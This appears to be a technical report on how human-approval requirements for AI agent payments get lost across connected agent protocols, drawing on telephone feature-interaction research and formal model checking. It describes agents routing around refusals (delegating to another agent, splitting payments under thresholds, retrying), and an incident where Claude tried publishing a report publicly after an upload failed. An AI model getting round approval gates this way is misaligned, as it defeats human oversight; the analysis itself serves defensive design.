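None of these cases depends on telephone wires. Calder and colleagues mention work by Hall, an AT&T researcher, that applied telephony techniques to email. Email is more like agent protocols than the old telephone network was, because separate organisations write its parts at different times and share only a message format and transfer rules.

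Hall modelled ten common email features, including forwarding, automatic replies, filters, encryption, digital signatures and remailers, which hide a sender's address. Using human intuition, simulation and a formal measure of test coverage, Hall found 27 interactions between them, but may have missed some because the search relied partly on intuition. Hall then worked out the most natural repair for each undesirable interaction and concluded that nine of the ten features needed revision after they had been combined, along with a custom user interface. Careful work on each feature separately would therefore not have been enough.

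Zave's FAQ sheet shows how such an interaction can expose a secret even when each feature works as described. Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, so she knows only his anonymous address. He then goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real address, and the automatic reply goes to her from that address, revealing who he is.

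New technology removes some causes of feature interactions but leaves most of them. Zave answers "Not a chance" when asked whether internet telephony would make the problem go away. Of the eight common causes on the FAQ sheet, only the overloading of signals gets better, because an internet message can have as many fields as its designers like. The others include conflicting goals, several possible treatments for one condition, and protocols designed for two parties but used by more. Calder and colleagues add that a standard format for the data that components exchange doesn't prevent interactions, because the components also need to interpret the data in the same way. An MCP tool's schema is such a format. It can specify for every client that an amount must be a number, but it doesn't specify whose approval that amount requires.

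### Finding interactions before deployment

One remedy is to check each new feature against the existing ones before selling it. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 features make 28 pairs, 35 make 595 and 100 make 4,950. More checks than this are needed, because a feature can also interact with another copy of itself, as when A forwards to B, B forwards to A, and the call loops. Some pairs also need more than one check. Screening and forwarding need at least two, one with both features on A's line and one with screening on A's line and forwarding on B's. Some interactions may involve three features, and 35 features make 6,545 groups of three.

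Each check is also a large job. Au and Atlee describe a feature as a state machine, which lists the feature's possible states and the events that move it between them. Their software combines the machines and explores every state the combination can reach, looking for problems such as one feature consuming a signal that another was waiting for. A call with three-way calling has about 200 transitions between states, and one with call waiting has about 1,000. With three-way calling on one user's line and call waiting on another's, there are more than 5,000, mostly because the two features' steps can occur in so many orders.

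The software detected 11 of the benchmark's 23 interactions (one of the 22 examples contains two). Au and Atlee expected to detect four more after adding a check for violated assumptions. All four involve call screening, and they include the forwarding and operator cases above. So the method had the most trouble with the examples that most resemble a lost approval requirement. To find them, an engineer must first write down what screening assumes about logical connections, which requires choosing between the two readings.

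Companies can save work by filtering, a quick first pass that discards unlikely combinations so that engineers can study the rest. Calder and colleagues found this the most coherent approach among the software engineering methods, although few of those methods had published results at industrial scale. They also acknowledge that most experiments in formal analysis covered only a few features and looked for interactions the researchers already knew about, although the aim was to find new ones.

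Combining telephone features is difficult partly because adding features is non-monotonic, which means a statement that was true of the original service may be false after the addition. For example, "the telephone that answers is the one the caller dialled" was true of every call until someone invented call forwarding. Engineers therefore can't simply keep their old proofs and add one for the new feature.

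### A fixed order along the call

Another remedy is to put the features in order. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave designed Distributed Feature Composition, in which a call passes through a chain of separate feature modules. The caller's features come first, then those of the person called, and each group follows a set order of precedence. Each module receives signals from its neighbours and may pass them on, change them or stop them. A module with nothing to do passes everything through, so developers can add a new module without rewriting the others.

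Voice mail and call blocking show why the order matters. Call blocking plays an unwelcome caller a ringing tone without ringing any telephone. If voice mail comes before blocking in the chain, it receives the ringing tone, treats the call as unanswered after a while, and takes a message from the person the subscriber wanted to avoid. Putting blocking first fixes this without new code in either module, because blocking then stops the call before voice mail receives it.

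Zave's project page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, refers to a 2010 evaluation that drew on 12 years of experience and two major telecommunication systems built this way. That is far better evidence than most proposals in the survey have. But someone still has to work out the order of the features. Zimmer and Atlee tried to do this for 35 features in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* by sorting them into categories, and suggested that other researchers' methods could help order the features within each category.

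Running the features in order along the call also can't fix the screening case on its own, because A's screening runs before B's forwarding, which is when C's number first appears. The network could send the call back through A's features with the new number, but this would let A's list override B's setting and might reveal to A where B's calls go. Somebody would still have to decide that A wants the "reached" reading.

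### Settling conflicts during the call

By 2002 governments were opening telephone networks to outside suppliers, which made it harder to check features before deployment. Suppliers kept the details of their products private, and Calder and colleagues expected that soon nobody would even know of every feature in use. They concluded that networks could handle interactions between different suppliers' features only while the features were running.

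A feature manager in the network can watch calls and step in when features conflict. When more than one feature tries to handle the same event, a design by Marples and Magill treats this as an interaction. It tries out the possible responses, undoes them, and commits to one according to a simple order of priority. It needs no advance information about the features. But it would probably miss the screening case, because screening responds when A dials and forwarding responds later, when the call arrives at B's line.

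The alternative is negotiation, in which a software agent represents each feature or user and exchanges proposals with the others. These agents date from the 1990s and have no language model. For the call from A, B's agent might propose a connection to C. A's agent would reject it, and B's might then offer to take a message. In some designs the agents negotiate directly, while in others a separate negotiator suggests solutions or an arbitrator decides. Griffeth and Velthuijsen built a version for an experimental platform, but Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report of how well it worked. The telecoms company Mitel used a related method in its MediaPath product, where features posted their intended actions in a shared data space and could change one another's entries.

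Negotiation can work only if the agents can detect when their goals conflict. A's agent must know that A objects to talking to C, not just to dialling C's number, and B's agent must disclose where B's calls go. The old network gave features almost no way to exchange this information.

Many of the systems that worked during a call therefore ended the call when they found a conflict. Calder and colleagues ask whether this is so bad, since a single call costs very little and a cleverer solution might confuse the people on the line. A gate that fails closed does the same thing. Blocking a payment can cost more than dropping a call, for instance in late fees, but the company can usually pay the next day, whereas it may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

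### Signed records of diversion

A more recent remedy keeps a record of what happened to the call. To combat faked caller numbers, telephone networks can attach a signed token that gives the caller's number, the number called and the time. The signature covers the number called because Bob could otherwise copy the token from Alice's call to him, attach it to his own call to Carol, and appear to be Alice.

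Honest forwarding looks exactly like this fraud. When Bob's line forwards Alice's call, Carol's network receives a valid token for a call from Alice to Bob, and it no longer matches the telephone that is about to ring. Peterson (2021), in *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Diverted Calls*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8946, solves this with a second token. The network that forwards the call adds it and keeps the original:

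| Field | Original token | Token added on forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Alice | Alice |
| Number called | Bob | Carol |
| Diverted from | (none) | Bob |
| Who can sign it | Someone with authority over Alice's number | Someone with authority over Bob's number |

The signer of the second token needs no authority over Alice's number. If Carol's line forwards the call again, her network adds a third token, which records a diversion from Carol.

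The network at the final destination links the tokens into a chain. Each "diverted from" number must equal the number called in an earlier token, and the newest token must name the telephone now being called. Every token must name the same caller and have a valid signature, and the newest must be recent. Peterson recommends checking the original token's age too, because someone could otherwise add a new diversion to an old token. For calls that a trusted party transfers long after they began, a window of about three hours might be enough.

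This repairs Carol's blocking feature. The chain preserves Alice's number as the caller, so a blocking feature that checks the chain can find Alice on the list even though the call came through Bob's line. It doesn't help A's screening, because the tokens travel toward the person called and A's list is at the caller's end. The chain proves only that someone with authority over Bob's number diverted the call, not that Alice agreed to talk to Carol. The standard leaves each network to decide what to do with a call after checking the chain. A treasurer's signed approval would have the same mismatch if a bridge had a legitimate reason to rewrite the payment request after the treasurer signed it.

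### What telephone companies could rely on

A telephone company that ran its own exchanges could choose and enforce an order for its features. Cisco's *System Description Release 4.4*, a manual for one telephone switch, defines the points in a call at which features can start and covers which features take precedence over or inhibit others. The finance team can do something similar inside its own harness, but it can't tell the booking company what order the travel agent should run its checks in. Telephone companies lost some of this control when outside suppliers joined their networks. Calder and colleagues asked who would be responsible for fixing an interaction between two suppliers' services, and expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to settle the question more than technical ones.

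Telephone features also had fixed behaviour. Au and Atlee could describe call forwarding in two tables that listed how it responded to each event in each state. Nobody can write such a table for a language model, which may call a different tool when a user rewords the same request. Engineers can still specify the code around the model, so the test for interactions applies to gates, servers and bridges, provided that it allows for any tool call the model might make.

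Agents choose their own routes, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. The dialled number and the subscribers' features largely determined where a telephone call went, and B's forwarding setting existed before A picked up the telephone. An agent chooses among tools and other agents while it works, and may choose differently after an error or a refusal. Callers had some choice too, since they could ask the operator for C. But the telephone company had built the routes and could list them, while the finance team can't list every agent that the contractor's assistant might find and hand the trip to.

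## How approval requirements fail across agent connections

The finance team can't list every route an agent might take to its bank account, but it can list seven ways a route can lose the treasurer's approval. Each breaks at least one of the six conditions on an approval. None requires an attacker, and in most cases every program works as its documentation describes. This grouping is inferred from the six conditions, and the companies whose products appear below don't use it.

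These faults rarely show in one log. The gate's log lists prompts and answers, the payment server's log lists payments, and different companies may keep them. Somebody has to match each payment above $1,000 to an approval, which is much easier if both logs include the same request number.

### A second client reaches the tool without the gate

The coding assistant's $2,600 payment to a hosting company is the simplest example. The payment never went through the treasurer's approval gate, so coverage failed, and the only person the assistant could have asked was the developer.

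This fault is likely wherever the approval requirement is set for a caller instead of the tool. In n8n's software for building automated workflows, for example, a developer turns on human review for the tools connected to an AI agent in a workflow, according to the company's *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls*. A second workflow with its own agent would need its own setting, even if both agents call the same payment server.

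A gateway in front of the server can cover more callers. TrueFoundry, which sells one, lets a company hold MCP tool calls until a designated approver answers. According to its documentation, this applies only to calls that go through the gateway to servers and tools named in the policy. The policy doesn't cover a harness that still has an older, direct connection to the payment server, or a script that calls the bank without using MCP.

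Refusals are also weaker when the agent has another route to the same result. If the treasurer refuses a payment and the agent then delegates the job to another agent that can pay, the refusal has changed only how the payment is made. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar incident inside the company, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked it. Nobody had refused the upload, but a harness returns a refusal to the model in much the same way as an error, and the model may respond to either by trying something else.

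The server's log shows a payment of 2,600 dollars that is missing from the gate's log. If both clients share one credential, the server's log won't show that a second client exists, so giving each client its own is worth the small effort.

### A bridge drops or changes the requirement

An approval requirement on a tool is often just a flag in the tool's description or in a settings file. Each program that passes the tool on has to copy the flag and act on it. Suppose the finance team marks send_payment with a private field meaning "treasurer approves above 1,000 dollars", and a bridge copies only the tool's name, description and argument schema. The harness at the far end then lists send_payment with no approval requirement, and the same happens for every client behind the bridge.

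The same thing can happen inside one harness. Agno's framework for building agents lets developers list the tools that need confirmation. The user shubham reported in *MCPTools doesn’t respect requires_confirmation_tools parameter* that version 2.2.3 ignored this list for tools from an MCP server. Agno's usual routine for registering a tool checks the list and sets a confirmation flag. According to the report, the component for MCP tools skipped that routine and created its own records, which had no flag. The user expected a call to the update_data tool to pause the run, but the tool ran immediately. Agno's staff said they knew of no workaround.

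Agno announced on 29 January 2026, in *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls*, that confirmation "now correctly applies" to MCP tools. A developer using the affected version could have seen the confirmation setting work on a local tool and had no reason to suspect that it did nothing for a tool from a server.

Teams of agents also got support for human confirmation later than single agents did. In *Is there a way to pause an agent tool call*, shubham asked whether a team would pause if one member's tool needed confirmation, and Agno's staff answered that teams didn't support this yet. Agno's *Richer human-in-the-loop controls for multi-agent teams* (2026) announced this support on 12 February.

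Leo, a developer using Google's Agent Development Kit, reported a similar problem in an undated discussion. The confirmation prompt didn't appear when the tool sat inside an agent that another agent used as a tool, or when the agent was available over A2A. The only reply came from Google's automated answering agent, which said the behaviour was expected but included a notice that its answer might be wrong. Leo didn't report whether the tool then ran or stayed blocked. If it ran, the connection had removed the approval requirement, but if it stayed blocked, the only harm was that the job never finished.

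Some bridges keep the approval requirement but change its meaning. Suppose the payment server sends the travel agent a request to confirm the 1,850-dollar hotel payment. The travel agent turns the request into an A2A pause for more input, the contractor's assistant asks the contractor whether the price is acceptable, and the contractor says yes. The contractor, who wants the room, has answered a request meant for the treasurer.

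In a milder example, TrueFoundry's gateway returns a successful result while a call waits for approval, with a note in the metadata that the approval is pending. Wang (2026) points out in *The Human Gate*, an article for the company, that this is TrueFoundry's own convention and that a client needs explicit support for it. A client that reads only "successful" could report to the clerk that the supplier has been paid. No unapproved payment would have occurred, but the clerk's records would be wrong. If the treasurer denies the request and the client calls again, the gateway opens a new request and returns "pending" again, which a client could treat as the original wait.

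These losses persist partly because nobody has the job of preventing them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* that none of the five protocols they studied assigns responsibility for enforcing controls across a bridge.

A skipped approval shows up in a harness's log as a missing event. Agno, for example, emits an event when a run pauses for confirmation, so if a tool on the confirmation list ran without one, that indicates the fault. A team can also check for the fault before it causes harm by requiring confirmation for a harmless MCP tool after each upgrade and making sure the run pauses.

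### Software answers a prompt meant for a person

Suppose the booking company has a second AI agent supervise its approval queue. The travel agent requests $1,850 for the hotel, and the supervising agent approves it. The gate holds the payment until it receives an approval, as its settings require. But no person with authority saw or approved the payment, so the entitled approver and comprehension conditions both fail.

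Some products offer this arrangement openly. According to MCPlexer's *Tool Approvals*, MCPlexer, a bridge between harnesses and MCP servers, can hold a call until "a human (or another agent)" approves or denies it. Agents can use three built-in tools to list, approve and deny pending requests. A session can't approve its own requests, so approval has to come from another session, the dashboard or a system process. This rule prevents an agent from approving its own call, but two sessions may belong to the same person or run the same model. The rule also doesn't establish that the approver has authority over the payment.

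Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* likewise describes confirmation as coming from "a human or supervising system". The harness accepts either a click in its own interface or a message from the user or the calling application. The application's developer therefore decides whether to ask a person for confirmation.

A software approver also needs protection from the agent it reviews. MCPlexer asks the calling client to justify its request and shows the justification to the reviewer. This may help a human reviewer, but if the reviewer is a language model, the agent seeking approval has supplied part of the model's input. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews tool calls in place of the user, takes the opposite approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of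 the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous.

The problem is hard to avoid in unattended runs because nobody is there to approve a call. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has by default denied any call that needs approval in these runs, unless the developer has set a different mode or supplied a rule or script that approves the call. A script that approves payments still replaces a person's approval with an automated one, but only because someone decided to write the script.

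The fault is easy to find in MCPlexer's log, which records whether an agent, the dashboard or a system process resolved each request. An MCP server that requests approval through elicitation has no such record and receives the same "accept" whether a person or an agent answered. Its operator can only look for indirect signs, such as answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the question.

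### The wrong person approves

The booking company's travel agent calls the finance team's payment server under a service account, and the server sends approval requests to the account's registered owner, an operations manager at the booking company. The manager sees a hotel booking from the company's own travel agent, like those they approve every day, and clicks yes. The manager understands the booking and has authority over the agent, but not over the finance team's money.

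This is a version of what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

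The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and finds none satisfactory. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because sending output elsewhere is useful. It can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

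Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the operators, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

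The travel agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts on the contractor's request with the booking company's credential, and the payment server checks only the credential. Hardy's case had no approval step, but it suggests that a gate that selects the approver by the identity on the call will send the request to someone responsible for the deputy, who may have no authority over what the deputy is about to change.

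The Model Context Protocol has its own account of the confused deputy, for proxy servers that connect many MCP clients to one outside service. The danger arises when four conditions hold together:

- The proxy uses one fixed identity with the outside service, whichever client is asking.
- New clients can register themselves with the proxy.
- The outside service's login system remembers that the user has already consented to the proxy.
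- The proxy doesn't ask the user to consent to each client separately.

When a user agrees to let a trusted client reach the service, the login system treats this as agreement to the proxy. If a different client later comes through the same proxy, the login system recognises the proxy and skips the consent screen, so the new client can gain access the user never agreed to. The protocol requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before sending anyone to the outside login. The proxy's consent page must name the client and show the access it requests. The July 2026 revision deprecated the kind of self-registration involved, but the problem remains for proxies that still support it.

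This case concerns authorization to connect, but the same mistake can affect approvals. If a payment gate stores an approval under a bridge's identity, the approval covers everyone who uses the bridge.

An approval gate can identify an approver correctly and still accept an approval that person has no authority to give. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (2026) describes a bug in OpenClaw, an agent program, that let people authorized to approve exec actions approve plugin actions as well.

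The logs may look normal, with a request, an approval and a payment in order. The sign of the fault is that every request comes from the same service account. The Model Context Protocol describes a related risk when a server forwards a client's access token to another service. The second service's log may then show the request as coming from someone other than the server that sent it. The protocol forbids servers to accept tokens that weren't issued for them. To find the fault, an auditor needs log fields showing who started the job and who approved it, and a list of who may approve what.

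### A broad approval covers calls the approver never saw

The clerk asks an agent to settle the month's hosting costs. The harness shows the treasurer one prompt to delegate the task to a purchasing agent, and the treasurer approves. The purchasing agent pays a 2,600-dollar hosting invoice, renews a domain name for 1,150 dollars, and prepays the next month for 2,400 dollars to get a discount. All three payments plausibly fall within the task. But the treasurer saw only the delegation prompt, not the payees or amounts, so match and comprehension both fail.

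When an agent delegates a task, the subagent can't tell whether the user authorized it. Anthropic's engineers explain that the delegating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorized to the subagent. Auto mode therefore reviews each task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request, and reviews the subagent's actions when the work comes back.

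Judging how far a person's consent extends is difficult even for software built to do it. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and auto mode let 17 per cent of the actions through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite shared history.

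A single command can be as broad as a delegated task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script.

Time-limited grants have the same effect by design. In TrueFoundry's gateway, an approval can last for one execution or for a set period. The grant applies to a combination of requester, server and tool. The approver sees the arguments of the call that prompted the request, but Wang states that a time-based grant lets later calls with different arguments run without another review. Wang recommends one-time approval for irreversible actions, or an additional rule about the arguments.

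TrueFoundry's documentation treats calls as the same if they share a requester, server and tool, and repeated calls reuse a pending request. Wang describes a one-time approval as tightly bound to the pending execution. A company that uses the gateway for payments should also test what happens to a one-time approval if the amount changes between the request and the retry.

One advantage of broad approvals is that people seem to read them more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Approving a plan that lists payees and amounts could therefore work well, provided that the harness restricts the agent to the listed payments. The harness cannot precisely enforce a plan that only describes intentions in prose.

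In the logs, one approval precedes several payments with different payees or amounts. If the approval was for a delegation, the payments may have no approval number.

### An approval is reused

The treasurer approves a payment of 4,200 dollars to a supplier. The payment server pays, but its reply gets lost, so the client sends the call again and the server pays a second time. The right person understood and approved exactly this payment, so every condition except freshness may hold.

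Retries are normal in MCP because a client calls again after its user answers a server's question. According to an Agentic AI Foundation article, any working copy of the server can take that call. This helps when a machine fails, but makes it harder to ensure that each confirmation is used only once. If each copy keeps its own list of accepted confirmations, two copies can accept the same one. The copies need a shared list, and they have to mark a confirmation as used before paying.

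A standing grant makes the repeat look legitimate. Suppose the treasurer approves the clerk's request for thirty minutes under rules like TrueFoundry's time-based grants:

| Time | Event | What the grant allows | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The clerk's agent asks to pay a supplier 4,200 dollars | Nothing yet | None |
| 10:04 | The treasurer approves for thirty minutes | Calls to send_payment for this requester | None |
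| 10:05 | The agent calls again and the server pays 4,200 dollars | The payment | None |
| 10:06 | The agent repeats the call after losing the reply, and the server pays again | The payment | Freshness |
| 10:20 | The agent pays another supplier 9,500 dollars | The payment | Match and comprehension |
| 10:35 | The agent asks to pay a third supplier 1,200 dollars | Nothing, so the gateway asks again | None |

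The treasurer approved 4,200 dollars but paid out 17,900, even though the gateway followed its settings throughout. Under these rules, each grant applies to only one requester, which limits the damage. But if ten employees share a service account, the gateway treats them as one requester, so a grant obtained for any of them covers all ten.

An auditor can find the repeated payment by searching for two payments with the same approval number, or for identical payments made a few minutes apart. TrueFoundry's results include a request identifier for matching a call to its approval. Identical payments aren't proof of a repeat, because a company can owe a supplier the same sum twice. The log therefore also needs the invoice number.

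### The effect is reached in pieces

An agent has to pay a supplier $10,800 and makes twelve payments of $900. Each is below the $1,000 approval threshold, so the treasurer gets no prompt. The formula for approvals remains true because it covers only payments above $1,000, and there were none. But if the action that matters is moving $10,800 to one supplier, coverage has failed because that action never went through the approval gate.

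Payments may be split for innocent reasons, such as a supplier sending twelve monthly invoices or a contract allowing instalments. A poor error message can also lead to splitting. If the payment tool refuses a call and reports that amounts above 1,000 dollars need approval, a model may well try smaller amounts next, which would make the refusal ineffective too.

The natural way to write an approval rule is to set a threshold for each call. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit includes an example that requires confirmation for reimbursements greater than 1,000. The example function checks each call's amount without considering earlier calls, though a developer could add a check on past payments.

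A better rule keeps a running total. Let S be the sum of the payments to one payee in the past thirty days that ran without approval, and let a be the amount of the next payment. The gate asks for approval if:

> S + a > 1,000

The first payment of 900 dollars goes through. For the second, S + a is 1,800, so the gate sends the payment to the treasurer for approval. No more than 1,000 dollars can reach a payee within thirty days without approval, no matter how the agent divides the money. This rule is still a safety property, like a capped approval.

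A limit on the total paid to each payee works only if one component counts every payment. If the limit is 1,000 dollars and three clients each keep their own total, each can send 900 dollars to the same supplier, for a total of 2,700 dollars without an approval prompt. With k clients, the effective limit is k × 1,000 dollars. An agent could also spread the money over several payees, as a travel agent normally does when it books a flight, a hotel and a car. A limit on the total paid to all payees would cover this, but a company that pays two hundred small invoices a month would then get prompts for most of them.

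Lowering the threshold to zero wouldn't solve the problem either. The treasurer would see twelve unremarkable requests for 900 dollars each and might never notice that they made up one large payment. The prompt has to show the running total as well as the new amount. Auto mode similarly treats a chain of shell commands as one action.

Neither the approval log nor any single line of the payment log contains anything unusual. The pattern appears only when someone totals the payments to each payee over a period. Payments that cluster just under the threshold are another sign.

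### Too many gates

Adding more gates to fix these faults can make a person approve the same action several times. Suppose the harness, then a gateway, and finally the payment server each send an approval request for the 4,200-dollar invoice, with the server using elicitation. If all three requests reach the treasurer, forty invoices produce 120 prompts.

Developers can stack approval gates without meaning to. Cloudflare's guide for agent developers describes elicitation as a pause added by the MCP server's developer, and workflow approval as one added by the application's developer. Wang notes that TrueFoundry's gateway and harness can each hold the same tool call. Unless the components exchange approvals, the second gate has no record that the treasurer has already answered.

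An approval prompt is a duplicate if the same person has to answer the same question about the same call again. If a company wants both the treasurer and a budget holder to approve a large payment, the second prompt adds another person's judgement, so it isn't a duplicate. Refusals can also produce duplicates. In TrueFoundry's gateway, a denial applies only to the current request, and the next call raises a new one. An agent that keeps calling can therefore send the treasurer the same question until the treasurer approves.

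Most figures on how people respond to permission prompts come from programming. Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and the company reported 97 per cent in its August 2026 post. The two figures may have been measured differently, so they don't establish a trend. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a perfect reviewer would approve too.

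The same post has more direct evidence that people stop reviewing approval requests. One quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

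Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A treasurer responsible for a real bank account may well do better than 13.6 per cent. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were similar throughout.

Because of that fall, three stacked prompts to a tired reviewer can catch fewer dangerous requests than one prompt to a fresh reviewer. If a tired reviewer catches 5 per cent of dangerous requests at each prompt, three prompts for the same request catch 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a single prompt early in the session. The 14 per cent assumes that the reviewer considers each prompt afresh, which is unlikely by the third. This illustration uses Anthropic's rates, which are for commands, not payments.

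Surveys also find that attention to permission requests varies, though people give a more favourable account of themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. They found that 47.7 per cent reported reading them carefully, 33.6 per cent skimming them and 20.6 per cent approving by default, with some people giving more than one answer. One third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, so people may save some attention for prompts that look serious.

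Switching prompts off causes visible problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompting. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, and that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the user trusts.

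Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of eighteen actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who got a prompt for every action approved 96 of 238 out-of-task actions, or 40.3 per cent. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, which reduced their prompts to about eleven each. They approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions that reached them, or 66.8 per cent.

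The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the second group saw prompts only where their own rules called for them, and Yan added participants to that group later. Still, fatigue can't easily explain why people with fewer prompts approved more. They may have felt protected already because they had written a rule to "ask first." Approval also varied with the type of action. In the group with a prompt for everything, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post about the user's travels.

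For the treasurer, this evidence favours a few prompts about payments that matter, each showing the payee, the amount and the running total. But removing duplicate prompts can result in no prompt at all if the harness and the server each leave it to the other. Before removing a gate, the finance team has to identify one that covers every route to the account and reaches the treasurer, and keep it.

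In the table below, "fails" means the fault itself breaks the condition, and "may fail" means it does so only in some cases. A dash means the fault doesn't by itself affect the condition.

| Fault | Coverage | Entitled approver | Match | Freshness | Comprehension | Effective refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second client reaches the tool without the gate | Fails | May fail | – | – | – | May fail |
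| A bridge drops or changes the requirement | Fails if dropped | May fail | – | – | – | May fail |
| Software answers a prompt meant for a person | – | Fails | – | – | Fails | – |
| The wrong person approves | – | Fails | – | – | May fail | – |
| A broad approval covers unseen calls | – | – | Fails | – | Fails | – |
| An approval is reused | – | – | – | Fails | – | – |
| The effect is reached in pieces | Fails for the total | – | – | – | May fail | May fail |

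## Formal and experimental tests of connected agent protocols

The evidence for the seven faults comes from reasoning, product documentation and individual bug reports. Researchers have also searched for such failures systematically. Some describe two connected protocols mathematically and use software to search for sequences of steps that lead to failure. Others read or run real programs and count how many have an approval step. The formal work covers connections between protocols but addresses approval only occasionally, while the counts of approval steps are limited to MCP.

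The broadest formal study is by Zheng and colleagues, who published the AgentThread framework in June 2026 and applied it to MCP, A2A, the Agent Client Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol.

### From a specification's text to a state machine

AgentThread describes each protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. A program called TLC then tries the steps in every order, up to a limit. It looks for a state that breaks an invariant, a condition that should be true in every state the system can reach. If TLC finds such a state, it prints the steps that lead there as a counterexample.

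Getting from a specification to TLA+ takes four steps:

1. The researchers collect the protocol's documents, schemas, examples and code. They rank these sources, with the text of the specification first, and record any disagreement that the ranking can't settle.
2. Software helps them extract each clause that affects security, with its place in the text, the party it binds and its force (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or unspecified). A check rejects any clause whose source passage isn't in the document.
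3. The clauses become structured records. Some describe a step: who acts, what must already be true and what changes. Others state a condition to check.
4. A compiler turns the records into TLA+. If a clause has two possible readings, TLC tries both.

For MCP this produced 37 clauses, 11 steps and 7 conditions, and a reader can trace each formula back to its source. The conditions are short. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier version of the study from March, give this one for delegation:

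> delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

One condition is that an agent may pass on to another agent only powers it originally had. Another is that the user must explicitly consent to sensitive operations before they run. The second condition is close to coverage. The TLC model checker checks these conditions state by state, so they are all safety properties.

### Thirty-five findings inside single protocols

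Zheng and colleagues planned eleven checks for each of the five protocols. Of these 55 checks, ten were out of scope, ten passed and 35 failed. Their summary lists twelve of the failures as confirmed in software, but their list of individual tests includes more confirmed failures for the Agent Client Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol, so twelve may be too low.

The researchers sort the failures by whether the protocol breaks a MUST requirement, falls short of a SHOULD recommendation, or has no rule on the issue. In the last case, the protocol falls short only of the researchers' own standard.

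The distinction matters for the consent check, which failed in all five protocols. In MCP the check is based on a recommendation (a "SHOULD"), and A2A has no consent rule. Both results were predictable from the specifications. TLC proves that an operation can run without consent under the modelled rules, and it produces a trace that engineers can try on software.

### Joining two protocols with a bridge

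AgentThread combines the steps of two protocols in one formal model and adds the actions of a bridge between them, such as turning an MCP tool's output into the input of an A2A task. Each bridge action needs a right from a fixed list, for example the right to use a credential, so a counterexample shows which of the bridge's rights made the failure possible.

The researchers wrote 43 conditions, which they call obligations, for eight connections. Thirty-one ask whether the connection opens a path that should stay closed, such as one from untrusted text to an agent's powers. The other twelve are controls, which ask whether the bridge keeps to its own limits and doesn't, for instance, invent a login. TLC found counterexamples to 30 of the 43:

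| Connection | Obligations | Failed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge gives an agent extra authority |
| One MCP server behind another | 7 | 5 | Planted instructions and misplaced trust travel along the chain |
| MCP and the Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | An operation runs without the consent it needs |
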